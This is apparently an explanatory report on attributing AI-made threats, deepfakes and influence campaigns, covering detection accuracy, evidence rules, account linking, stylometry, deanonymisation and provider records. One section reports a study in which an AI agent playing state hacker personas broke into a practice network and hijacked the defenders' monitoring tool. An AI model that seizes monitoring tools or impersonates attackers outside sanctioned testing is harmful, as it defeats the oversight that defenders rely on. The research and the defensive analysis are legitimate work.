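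A synthetic voice does not prove that the person it imitates is innocent, because anyone can clone their own voice, use it to make a threat and then claim to have been framed. A genuine recording can also point to the wrong person if somebody has edited it or posted it under a false name. The danger of a threat doesn't depend on whose voice delivers it. In the Boone County call, real people demanded money, although the daughter's voice was fake.

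A case at Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows that the three questions are separate. In January 2024 several staff members received an email with a recording in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread on social media, the school district put Eiswert on leave, and strangers sent threats. Most of those people had assumed he was guilty because the voice sounded like his.

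Police consulted two outside experts. One found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards, with background noise added, and the other concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. Their findings effectively cleared Eiswert but did not identify a suspect. According to the police, account records connected the email address to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whose handling of school money Eiswert had been investigating. They arrested Darien in April 2024, about three months after the recording appeared. In 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and was sentenced to four months in jail.

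The account records would have been just as useful if Darien had hired a human impersonator instead of using AI. Detecting the AI mattered mainly to Eiswert, who needed it to clear his name.

### How well people recognise fakes

Listeners are only a little better than guessing at telling whether a voice is AI-generated. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* reports about 60% accuracy for clones made by a commercial system. Teaching people about scams may not help much. In a small test by Bhatti and colleagues, participants who had received phishing education still misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips.

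People's accuracy at detecting voice deepfakes varies widely with the test. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put it between 60% and 80%, but one found 42% among university students. Participants who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. This suggests that relatives and colleagues may also be easy to fool, although one professor's voice is limited evidence. Accuracy was lowest, at 16%, for recordings that mixed real and fake speech, which is close to what one of the Pikesville experts described. The review also cites studies in which training improved people's performance.

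*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which people told real images from AI-generated ones with 62% accuracy. The study drew on about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 online quiz players, so the figure is reliable for quiz images. It is a weaker guide to how well someone already frightened or angry would judge a picture chosen to deceive them.

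Zhang and colleagues consider people close to chance at recognizing AI text as well, but one study found that people who often use AI for writing can do much better. In early 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to sort 300 articles into human and AI writing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one article. They had whole articles to read, so they may do worse on a threat that is a single sentence.

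### How well detectors do

Automated deepfake detectors perform much worse on material from the internet than on academic tests. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online the year before. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video than on earlier academic tests, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

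Detectors are unreliable partly because they look for faint traces that ordinary handling destroys. Platforms compress uploads, and people crop, re-record and repost them. A voicemail has already passed through a phone network that discards much of the sound. Detectors are also trained on the output of existing generators, so they can miss fakes made by a new one. Companies such as banks that use a customer's voice as a password have a related problem. Zhang and colleagues report error rates of up to 23% for voice verification systems tested against high-quality synthetic speech.

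Most people who receive a suspicious video will never use a forensic tool and may ask a chatbot instead. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on 20 videos from OpenAI's Sora video generator after removing their visible watermarks. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Current chatbots may do better than those tested, but a chatbot's assurance that a video looks real is still poor grounds for accusing the person in it.

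### What an alarm is worth

Even when a detector is good, many of its alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and investigators run it on 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. It flags 90 of the fakes and 45 of the 900 genuine recordings. A third of its 135 alarms are therefore false, and each of those could lead somebody to dismiss real evidence.

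The same calculation can be done with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. An alarm from this detector is 18 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine recording (90% divided by 5%). Before the test, the odds that a recording was fake were 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 18 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, after an alarm.

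The reliability of a detector's alarm depends on its error rates and on how likely the recording was to be fake before the test. With this detector, about 15% of alarms would be right if 1% of the recordings were fake, and about 95% if half were. An investigator has to estimate the starting odds from the circumstances. A voicemail in which a sheriff's officer demands payment over missed jury duty is very probably a fraud of some kind before anyone runs a detector. A threatening voicemail from a former partner with a history of leaving them is probably genuine, so an alarm should carry less weight there.

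A detector's alarms also become less reliable if its accuracy drops outside the laboratory. If compression reduced the catch rate to 70% and raised the false alarm rate to 20%, the 1,000 recordings would produce 250 alarms, of which only 70, or 28%, would be correct. Both rates are invented, but the example shows why an investigator needs error rates for recordings like the one in question, which vendors' headline figures rarely provide.

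A pass from the detector is more informative in this example, because only 10 of the 865 recordings that pass are fake. That holds only if the forger did nothing to evade the detector, and a forger with access to the same detector may keep trying until a version passes.

Detectors often report a score such as "86% likely to be fake". According to a legal article in the committee's agenda book, such scores rarely account for other explanations, such as compression or odd lighting. The score also can't be read as the chance that a particular recording is fake, unless fakes are as common among the investigator's cases as in the data used to set the scores. A second detector helps less than it seems to, because the same compression may mislead both.

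### Accusing the wrong person

In a Texas federal case, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explaining why on the court record. The facts came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that AI produced the false material, and that nothing public suggests a forensic examination caught it. The rule-makers learned of the case from one judge's answer to a survey.

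People can be wrongly blamed even when nobody intends to frame them. In January 2026 a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Social media users asked AI tools to remove the mask from images of the agent. The images did not show what was under the mask, so the tools invented a plausible face. Others attached a name to that face and harassed people with the same name who had nothing to do with the shooting.

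Daniel distinguishes this from legitimate enhancement, such as adjusting the contrast of pixels that a camera did record. He thinks a generated face may be useful as a lead but should never serve as evidence of identity. Even using it as a lead is doubtful when the public sees it, because people act on leads.

The accused person may have very little time to respond. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, worries that someone could clone a spouse's voice, generate a threat and take the recording to a courthouse. He told NBC News that judges would sign the restraining order "every single time". Judges have good reason to act quickly, since waiting for a forensic report could get somebody killed. A prompt second hearing, at which the accused can ask for the original file and the phone that received it, is probably a better safeguard than delaying the order.

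### Dismissing a real threat as AI

The opposite error is to decide that a threat is fake and ignore it. Someone who means to do harm can use a synthetic voice to hide their identity. Police should therefore judge the danger by what the sender knows, wants and is able to do. A message that gives the recipient's new address, for example, is alarming whether or not the voice is real. Police should consider the voice when they search for a suspect.

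A guilty person can cast doubt on a genuine recording by calling it a deepfake. The best experiments on this advantage, known as the liar's dividend, concern politicians. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real misconduct by politicians and then saw invented responses from those politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

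That failure is less reassuring now than when the results came out in 2024, because people have since seen far better AI video and may be more willing to doubt what they see. The experiments also measured support for a public figure, not whether a police officer believes a victim's voicemail. Ferrara expects denial and delay to work better as fakes spread, though the experiments found no fall in general trust in the media.

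Prosecutors can also fail to prove that fabricated content is fake. In September 2026, Sandle reported in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* that a jury had acquitted the defendant in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle uses the case to ask how anyone can prove that content is AI-generated when it is almost indistinguishable from the real thing.

### Suspected deepfakes in court

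US federal courts currently let a jury hear a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice is usually enough. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted a disputed phone recording on that basis. Such a witness adds little once there is serious reason to suspect a clone, because clones often passed for their originals in Tang and Groh's test.

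State courts have reached opposite results on videos that might be deepfakes. In Iowa, a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept, and recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the man's hand. Police never recovered the device that made it. The defendant suggested that the video could be a deepfake but offered no evidence, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction (Brown 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). In February 2026, New York's highest court refused, by four votes to three, to accept videos that seemed to show the abuse of a child. The majority said that matching a room's furniture proves little, because forgers build on real footage. It also noted that a person who had held the videos had technical skill.

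New York's majority was right about how forgers work. Its approach, though, could leave a victim who doesn't have the original device with no way to prove a genuine video, as the dissenting judges pointed out. A draft federal rule, Rule 901(c), tries to deal with both problems in two steps:

1. The party that calls an item an AI fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make is not enough.
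2. If that party succeeds, the other side must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognises the voice would not ordinarily meet this standard.

The draft's official note also addresses the liar's dividend, reminding judges that they can already exclude general demonstrations of how easy faking is and stop lawyers from calling evidence fake without a basis. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises similar guidance for Canadian judges, which tells them not to accept a deepfake claim merely because the technology exists, but not to dismiss it out of hand either.

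Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa counts eight, at most two of which concern what a person could see or hear in the item. The others include missing file data, gaps in the record of who held the file, and a copy offered without the original. A harassment victim who kept only screenshots could give the other side several of these facts.

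The case against the rule is that courts may not need it. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen a litigant challenge an item as a deepfake. The law professor Ed Cheng argues that as fakes spread, jurors will learn to distrust recordings and rely more on the witnesses who present them. Capra answers that jurors would be fooled for a long time first. The survey can't settle this, because it misses fakes that nobody noticed.

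The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has moved slowly. In its May *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), it postponed the issue to its next meeting. At that meeting, in October, a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future, a warning also reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The rule was still an unapproved working draft, and even if the committee had approved it in the spring, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write evidence rules for AI.

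A separate proposal, Rule 707, would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability standards that apply to expert testimony, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. It would probably cover a detector score offered on its own. The committee has not adopted that rule either.

Neither rule would bind state courts, which hear most harassment cases and requests for protective orders, although many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. State judges have a short guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. It suggests they ask whoever offers suspicious evidence where it came from, who had access to it, whether anybody altered it and what else supports it.

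## Linking messages and accounts to one operator

A single threat may not contain enough information to identify its sender. But people who threaten others online often send more than one message, and covert campaigns send thousands. Investigators therefore work out which messages and accounts share an operator before they try to identify that operator. A mistake in one account, such as a recovery phone number in the operator's own name, can then reveal who runs all of them.

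*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) uses the term "information manipulation set" for the accounts, websites, stories and posting habits that seem to belong to one effort. The term comes from VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online. Scala treats such a set as a hypothesis. Analysts can warn the targets, or ask a platform to act, before anyone knows who runs it. They should also record the innocent explanations, since people who share a cause often post similar things at similar times without coordinating.

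Generative AI makes investigators more likely to mistake one operator for many, because a model can word every message differently. It also makes them more likely to mistake many operators for one, because people who use the same model tend to produce similar work.

### Domains, hosting and registration dates

Buying a web domain creates a record of the date and the seller, and the domain has to point to a server. Investigators search databases of past records for other domains that share a server, registration day, security certificate or visitor-counting code.

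A shared server is stronger evidence of a common operator when fewer other people use it. Suppose an operator with two websites puts them on the same server 60% of the time. If the server is small and two unrelated sites would share it once in 10,000 cases, the likelihood ratio is 6,000. If it belongs to a huge hosting company that hosts one site in 20, the ratio is only 12. These numbers are invented, but real cases differ by as much.

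AI has made it much easier to fill websites with content. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of AI-assisted campaigns for the research firm Graphika, reports that a Russia-linked operation called CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many posing as news outlets or political groups in the United States, France and Canada. Similar page design used to suggest a single web designer. Design is now much weaker evidence, because a model can give each site its own look, and unrelated people who ask the same coding assistant for a website will probably get similar pages on the same few hosts.

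The registration records remain useful, because an operator in a hurry buys domains in batches.

### Posting times and account ages

Analysts used to infer a time zone from when accounts posted, and automation from accounts that posted around the clock. They also looked for batches of accounts created on the same day.

These clues are becoming less useful. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that pro-Russia and pro-China accounts that misrepresented themselves or posted automatically came to behave more like ordinary users. They halved their number of posts and posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Operators also reused old accounts. One account, created in 2024 and presented as American, later shared a video smearing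 Armenia's prime minister during an election there, so its creation date did not help link it to that campaign.

The study does not show that AI caused the change. Operators may have learned to avoid X's bot detection, and some accounts that appear to have a sleep schedule may belong to real people. The number of accounts also stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, which would be unexpected if operators were using AI to create them in bulk.

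Two Six's classifier had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. This means that about 14 of every 100 accounts it flags would belong to people who had done nothing deceptive, and it misses about 17 of every 100 accounts it should catch. That error rate may be tolerable for measuring a trend, but it is too high to justify accusing the owner of any one account. The method also leaves out throwaway accounts and those that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, so the best-disguised operators may not appear in the figures.

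The relations between accounts are harder to disguise than each account's habits. Every year the study found about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers. In 2026, 72% of their posts contained original content, compared with 10% for the network as a whole, which mostly repeated what others had written. An operator can keep every account from posting at night, but spreading a message requires some accounts to repeat what others post.

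Someone being harassed can use timing in a similar way. If a new account appears within an hour of each block, or messages arrive only on days when the target has been to court, the pattern narrows the list of possible senders even if every message is written in a different style.

### Money and advertising accounts

A single card that pays for ten pages' advertisements is strong evidence that one operator runs the pages. Investigators look for shared cards, advertising accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and for payments from different accounts to the same one, though outsiders can see little of this data.

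AI has made the name on a bank account weaker evidence of who controls it, because a forged identity document may be enough to open one. Payments remain hard to fake, so a bank's records can link accounts even when the names on them are false.

Tracing a payment may identify only a contractor. The US sanctioned Russian companies over Doppelgänger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Fox News and The Washington Post, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, also linked the campaign to a Moscow marketing firm. A marketing firm has many customers, so two campaigns can share an advertising account but have different sponsors.

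In June 2025, OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, a probably Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and the comments beneath them. Graphika then saw other accounts on X using the same tactic for and against China, for Russia, for the Iranian opposition and for India's governing party. The campaigns ran weekly and sometimes used identical comments. No government would want all of those messages, so Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that a commercial operator was probably serving several clients. Someone who saw only the pro-China posts could reasonably have attributed the whole operation to China.

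### Repeated phrases and images

Copied text was once the easiest link to find, because searching for an unusual sentence turned up every account that had pasted it. As Scala points out, a model can now produce many differently worded versions of a message, which a search for exact duplicates will miss. It can also make a new picture for each account, so searching for other copies of a profile photo finds nothing.

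Investigators can still compare posts by meaning. A program turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters. This finds reworded copies, but it also groups people who sincerely hold the same opinion. A cluster is stronger evidence of a single operator when its posts share something that sincere people would be unlikely to produce independently, such as the same invented quotation or the same misspelling of a surname.

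Careless operators leave better links. Some CopyCop articles contained the operator's instructions to the model, and CopyCop's sites ran nearly identical headlines. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites and 16 social media accounts that Graphika traced to China, passed off articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as its own, and some of its thumbnail images still had CGTN's logo. The code of one site contained an image address that included the prompt used to generate a logo with DALL-E.

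Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made these campaigns faster and larger but not better, while Two Six Technologies found accounts growing more careful. Both findings can be true, because a review of exposed campaigns contains mostly careless ones, as does the record of exposed false flags. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy's firm and Two Six Technologies both sell this kind of analysis.

### How stylometry works

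Stylometry tries to identify an author from measurable habits of writing. It relies mainly on small, common words such as "but", "of" and "which", because writers choose them without much thought and use them whatever the subject. A well-known method, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, works as follows:

1. Collect the disputed text and samples that each suspect certainly wrote, preferably of the same kind and from the same period. Samples from people who are not suspects are needed too.
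2. Count how often each common word appears per thousand words.
3. For each word, work out how far each text lies from the average of the whole collection, in standard deviations. This stops the commonest words from swamping the rest.
4. For each suspect, take the difference from the disputed text on every word, ignore plus and minus signs, and average the differences. The result is called Delta, and a small Delta means a similar style.
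5. Repeat the procedure on texts whose authors are known, to learn how often it is wrong.

Suppose that people in the collection use "but" 5 times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and commas 50 times, with a standard deviation of 10. The disputed text has 7 and 40, so it scores +2 and −1 in standard deviations from the average. Anna's samples have 6.5 and 45, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. Ben's have 4 and 55, which gives −1 and +0.5. Anna's scores differ from the disputed text's by 0.5 and 0.5, so her Delta, the average difference, is 0.5. Ben's differ by 3 and 1.5, so his is 2.25. Anna is the closer match. A real analysis would use a hundred or more words.

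The method always produces a closest match, even if the author is not among the suspects, which is why the last step matters. If a Delta as low as Anna's turns up in 70% of comparisons between texts by the same person and 5% of comparisons between texts by different people, the likelihood ratio is 14. With ten equally likely suspects, that raises the chance that Anna wrote the text from 10% to about 61%. With a thousand, the chance rises from 0.1% to only 1.4%.

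The greatest obstacle in harassment cases is that the messages are short. Delta usually needs thousands of words, and a twenty-word threat might contain one "but" or none. Investigators can combine messages if they have grounds other than style for thinking that one person sent them all. Combining them because their styles seem similar would make the argument circular.

### Can a model write like one particular person?

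Writers could defeat stylometry by hand before language models existed. In experiments by Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt, published in 2012, stylometric methods did about as well as guessing when untrained volunteers tried to hide their own style or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Language models make disguise even easier, because anyone can ask a chatbot to reword a threat, and the writing habits in the result will be mostly the model's.

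Imitating a chosen person is harder. In 2025, Zhengxiang Wang and colleagues gave language models a few samples by each of more than 400 real writers, asked for new text in the same style, and checked the results with stylometric tests. The imitations were fairly close for news articles and emails but poor for blogs and forum posts, where people write more idiosyncratically. Most harassment is informal, so this slightly helps someone whose style an impostor has copied. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

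AI imitates a person's writing much better when it has more samples. Also in 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared trained writers' and AI's imitations of award-winning authors. Expert readers preferred the human imitations when the AI had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, readers preferred the AI's imitations, and AI detectors flagged only 3% of the passages, down from 97%. Most people haven't published novels, but a former partner or colleague may have years of their emails that could be used to train a model.

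A style match is weakest as evidence when an enemy could have collected and imitated the suspect's writing. A mismatch doesn't clear a suspect, since a guilty person could have used a chatbot to write the messages. Investigators would learn more from drafts on the suspect's device than from the finished text.

### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Language models can also help investigators connect an anonymous account to a named person. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published a method in which a model reads everything an account has posted and notes details that bear on identity, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby. A semantic search then finds people with similar profiles, and a model compares the best candidates and either picks one or declines to choose. Unlike stylometry, which analyzes writing style, this method depends mostly on what people reveal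 about themselves.

The researchers tested the method on accounts whose true matches they knew. They linked Hacker News users to LinkedIn profiles, matched people across Reddit film communities, and split individual Reddit users' histories in half to see whether the method could rejoin them. At 90% precision, it found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

In a test with 100 accounts, each with a true match, those rates would mean 68 correct names, seven or eight wrong ones and about 24 accounts without a name. An investigator who uses the method on a single harasser cannot tell from the output alone whether the name is wrong. The error rate could also be much higher in practice, because any name the method returns for a harasser without a LinkedIn profile is wrong.

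The test subjects may have been easier to find than a harasser would be. To have known answers to check against, the researchers used Hacker News users who had mentioned their other profiles, and such people are making little effort to hide. Someone who opens an account only to send threats reveals little about a job or a hobby. An impostor can also plant false details, such as being a dentist in Leeds, and lead the program to a real dentist there who has no connection to the account.

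The method can also be misused. A stalker can use it to find the new account of someone who has gone into hiding, and a government can use it on its critics. A victim's accounts may be easier to link than a stalker's, because victims usually write more about their own lives than the people who threaten them do.

### One model posing as five hacking groups

Investigators group break-ins much as they group accounts. Security firms record each hacking group's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK lists the techniques that researchers have seen each group use. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could pass for groups in that catalogue. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled hacking group that usually works for a state.

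The researchers gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, instructions based on the published profiles of five groups: APT28 and Sandworm (both part of the GRU), APT29 (part of Russia's foreign intelligence service), APT41 (a Chinese group) and Lazarus. Each persona attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on two linked organisations in a military exercise. It attacked each network twice, against a different AI defender each time, and the defender had a 30-minute head start. This made 20 trials of about six hours each.

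The attackers broke into the company network in all ten trials and took full control of between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, which has barriers between its parts, they failed or reached a stalemate in all ten. The persona did not affect who won.

All 20 trials began with scanning the network, listing the services that ran on it and guessing passwords. The profiles of all five groups already include these techniques, so this is weaker evidence of a shared AI fingerprint than it seems. Later, in eight of the ten company trials, the attacker took over Velociraptor, a tool that the defenders used to monitor their own machines, and sent commands through it. This pattern is more distinctive because none of the five profiles mentions it. But the network's builders had left preset passwords on the tool, so a human intruder might well have done the same.

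To measure the resemblance, the researchers counted how many of the techniques seen in the company trials appear in the imitated group's published profile.

| Imitated group | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an individual with access to a model can now plausibly pass for a state's hackers, and that attribution by TTPs is collapsing. But they also report that the attackers' footprints bore "little resemblance" to the assigned profiles, because the attackers used only 4% to 34% of the techniques that each group could have used on these networks. The percentages in the table measure how much of what the AI did matched the assigned profile, while the lower ones measure how much of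 the profile it used. An attacker that used only a few of a group's techniques, and no others, would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

Neither measure shows whether the AI could frame a particular group. Many groups steal stored passwords and move from machine to machine, so a 71% match with APT28 would mean little if the same techniques matched Lazarus almost as well. An analyst needs the ratio between the two match rates. The researchers put the problem down to imitations that are too generic. A generic imitation would leave an analyst unable to name anybody, which is much less dangerous than a convincing frame-up of APT28.

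The personas also lacked the traits analysts know these groups best for. None of them got in by phishing, wrote its own malware, encrypted its commands or erased its traces, as several of the real groups are known to do. The APT28 persona made 50,000 noisy password guesses on the military network, which should arouse suspicion about a supposed intelligence service. The trials did not include servers rented over months or a choice of victim, both of which helped expose earlier false flags. The researchers also did not ask human analysts to name the attacker from the evidence.

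The results also call for caution because the researchers used only one attacking model and one set of supporting software, although a preliminary check with different software reproduced the distinctive techniques of two personas, APT28 and APT29. The attacking model also drafted the reports of which techniques it had used, and a person then checked them. Most of the team work for Alias Robotics, a company that builds such agents and has an interest in how capable they look. However, stronger models have come out since June, and nothing in principle prevents one from writing its own malware. The experiment shows that a list of techniques is weak evidence by itself, as careful analysts already thought after Olympic Destroyer.

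### Fingerprints that AI adds

Using AI also creates new patterns that can link accounts, possibly including a persona that never wavers. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) describes an experiment in which four small models that can run on a personal computer each played eight political personas, from far left to far right. Each model played every persona in 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, replying once to the original post and once to a comment that had persuaded the post's author. Another run of one of the four models then scored the 11,520 replies for tone, style and politics.

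The persona's description affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the personas answered a counter-argument, they held to their ideology more firmly and wrote more extreme replies. Olejnik suggests investigators could look for accounts that are too consistent across different subjects. An operator who switches models to avoid detection would then still be recognisable if the persona's description stayed the same.

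The idea is promising but hasn't been tested as a detector. All the scored replies came from models, so the scores don't measure how many stubborn humans would look equally consistent, and political forums have plenty of them. A judge that also wrote some of the replies may favour its own habits. Olejnik also cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that most models express a persona's values less steadily than people do. The findings may differ because Kovač and colleagues used a questionnaire about values, while Olejnik scored political arguments.

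Texts generated in one batch may also resemble each other in structure. If an operator asks for fifty complaints about a mayor, the results may have no sentence in common and still raise the same points in the same order at about the same length. Fifty real residents would probably raise different points. The resemblance shows that the texts came from similar requests to a similar model, so it links accounts most convincingly when the requests were unusual. Two unrelated people who ask a chatbot for "an angry letter about parking" may also get similar letters. Only the provider's logs could show whether one customer had requested all the texts.

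Small models that run on the operator's own computer, like the four in Olejnik's experiment, leave no such logs. With these models, siblings and steady personas may be the only traces of the AI's role.

### The $129 million impersonation case

Investigators can do a lot without tracing the AI, as the largest recent impersonation prosecution shows. In November 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September. In the title of the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The charges are unproven, and the United States is still seeking the men's extradition.

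Prosecutors allege that the group took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 by imitating chief executives' voices and, in some cases, faces. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes an attempt in October 2024, when an employee of a New York investment firm received a message that seemed to come from the chief executive. The sender asked for a non-disclosure agreement and referred the employee to a lawyer, who was also an impostor. The employee authorised a $2.85 million transfer, which the firm's operations department stopped at the last moment.

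Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, lists victims including hospitals in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a Florida pet food company, but does not say how investigators identified the three men indicted. Nothing in the public details of the case suggests that investigators found them by analysing the fake voices, which would have led to the executives being imitated.

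The details include several ordinary kinds of evidence. The money went to bank accounts in the United States, Europe, the United Arab Emirates and China before the group turned it into cryptocurrency. Every victim had to know where to send the money, so even the failed transfer probably left an account number behind, and a number that appeared in two frauds would have linked them. Prosecutors also list Hazan's aliases, including "Superman Cash", and quote his boast of being the best money launderer in the world, which must have come from a message, a recording or somebody who heard it. Hazan also had a 2008 US conviction for bank fraud conspiracy, so American investigators already had a file on him.

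Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that Soall allegedly played the lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which was meant to stop employees from talking to their colleagues. A handwritten script in a suspect's possession connects that person to the calls in a way that a cloned voice can't. But police usually find such evidence in a search, after they already have a suspect.

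## Getting records from AI companies and platforms

Many people who use AI to write a threat or clone a voice do it through a company's website or app. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company may have a record of who asked for what. Investigators can use these records to answer questions that writing style and posting times leave open, such as whether one customer requested fifty differently worded complaints about a mayor.

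### What a provider may hold

OpenAI publishes counts of government demands for user data and divides that data into content and non-content. Content is the text and files that a user submitted or received. Non-content data includes the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. Investigators also ask for session records, which show when someone used the account and from which network address.

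| Record | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address and phone number given at sign-up | A link to other accounts that use the same address or number | Whether the name is real |
| Payment details | Which card or bank account paid, and so which bank to ask about its owner | Whether somebody stole the card; free accounts have no payments |
| Login times and network addresses | Which internet connection the user came through, and when | Who was typing, or where, if the user hid behind a VPN |
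| Prompts | What the user wanted, in which language, and often what else they were working on | Whether the user was telling the truth |
| Outputs | That the account produced a certain text, image or recording before it appeared in public | Who published it |

A provider's records can show what language a user wrote prompts in, a clue that fluent AI-generated English mostly hides from the public. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes accounts that wrote emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users typed their requests in the simplified characters of mainland China, while Hong Kong uses traditional ones, and they mostly worked mainland office hours. Users can also be frank with a chatbot about what they do. One member of a Cambodian romance scam gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

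An impostor who expects the provider to review their activity can easily type in Chinese during Beijing's working hours. Language and working hours are useful clues mainly because few users expect anyone to read their prompts.

### From a text to an account

Suppose that somebody has received a long, distinctive threat that looks machine-written. Tracing it through a provider would take four steps:

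1. The investigator saves the exact wording, or the original file, and establishes the earliest time at which it appeared.
2. The provider searches the outputs that it stored before that time, first for the same text and then for close variants.
3. The provider sets aside accounts in which the words appear only as something the user pasted in.
4. It retrieves the sign-up, payment and login details of any account that remains, and looks for other accounts that share them.

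The search has to tolerate small changes because operators edit their texts. In a campaign about an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, OpenAI found an article almost identical to one ChatGPT had produced, except that somebody had removed the long dashes often taken as a sign of AI writing. Images and recordings are harder to match because compression changes the whole file. The provider would need a stored copy to compare by eye or ear, or a fingerprint designed to survive compression. The investigator also has to know which provider to ask. A watermark, a hidden signal that some tools put in their output, could help identify it.

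The third step protects the recipient. Someone who gets a frightening message may well paste it into a chatbot and ask whether to call the police, which puts the same words in their own account. Short phrases are nearly useless as search terms for a similar reason. A search for "I know where you live" could return thousands of accounts, many belonging to thriller writers or people asking for advice.

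The best public evidence that a provider can find an account from the text of a chat is a warrant from Maine. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent was chatting with the unidentified administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some exchanges unrelated to the crime, including a question about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025 the government obtained a warrant that described the account by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, credentials, session histories and network addresses for April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

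OpenAI apparently answered with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers a false match highly unlikely, because the account had to contain one particular prompt and two long replies. She also asks how far back the company can search, how burdensome the search is, and whether it works equally well for free and paid accounts, but OpenAI has not said. The case is weaker evidence that such searches solve crimes, because agents did not need OpenAI's data to identify their suspect, according to Cyber Security News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*.

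### Seven posts from one prompt

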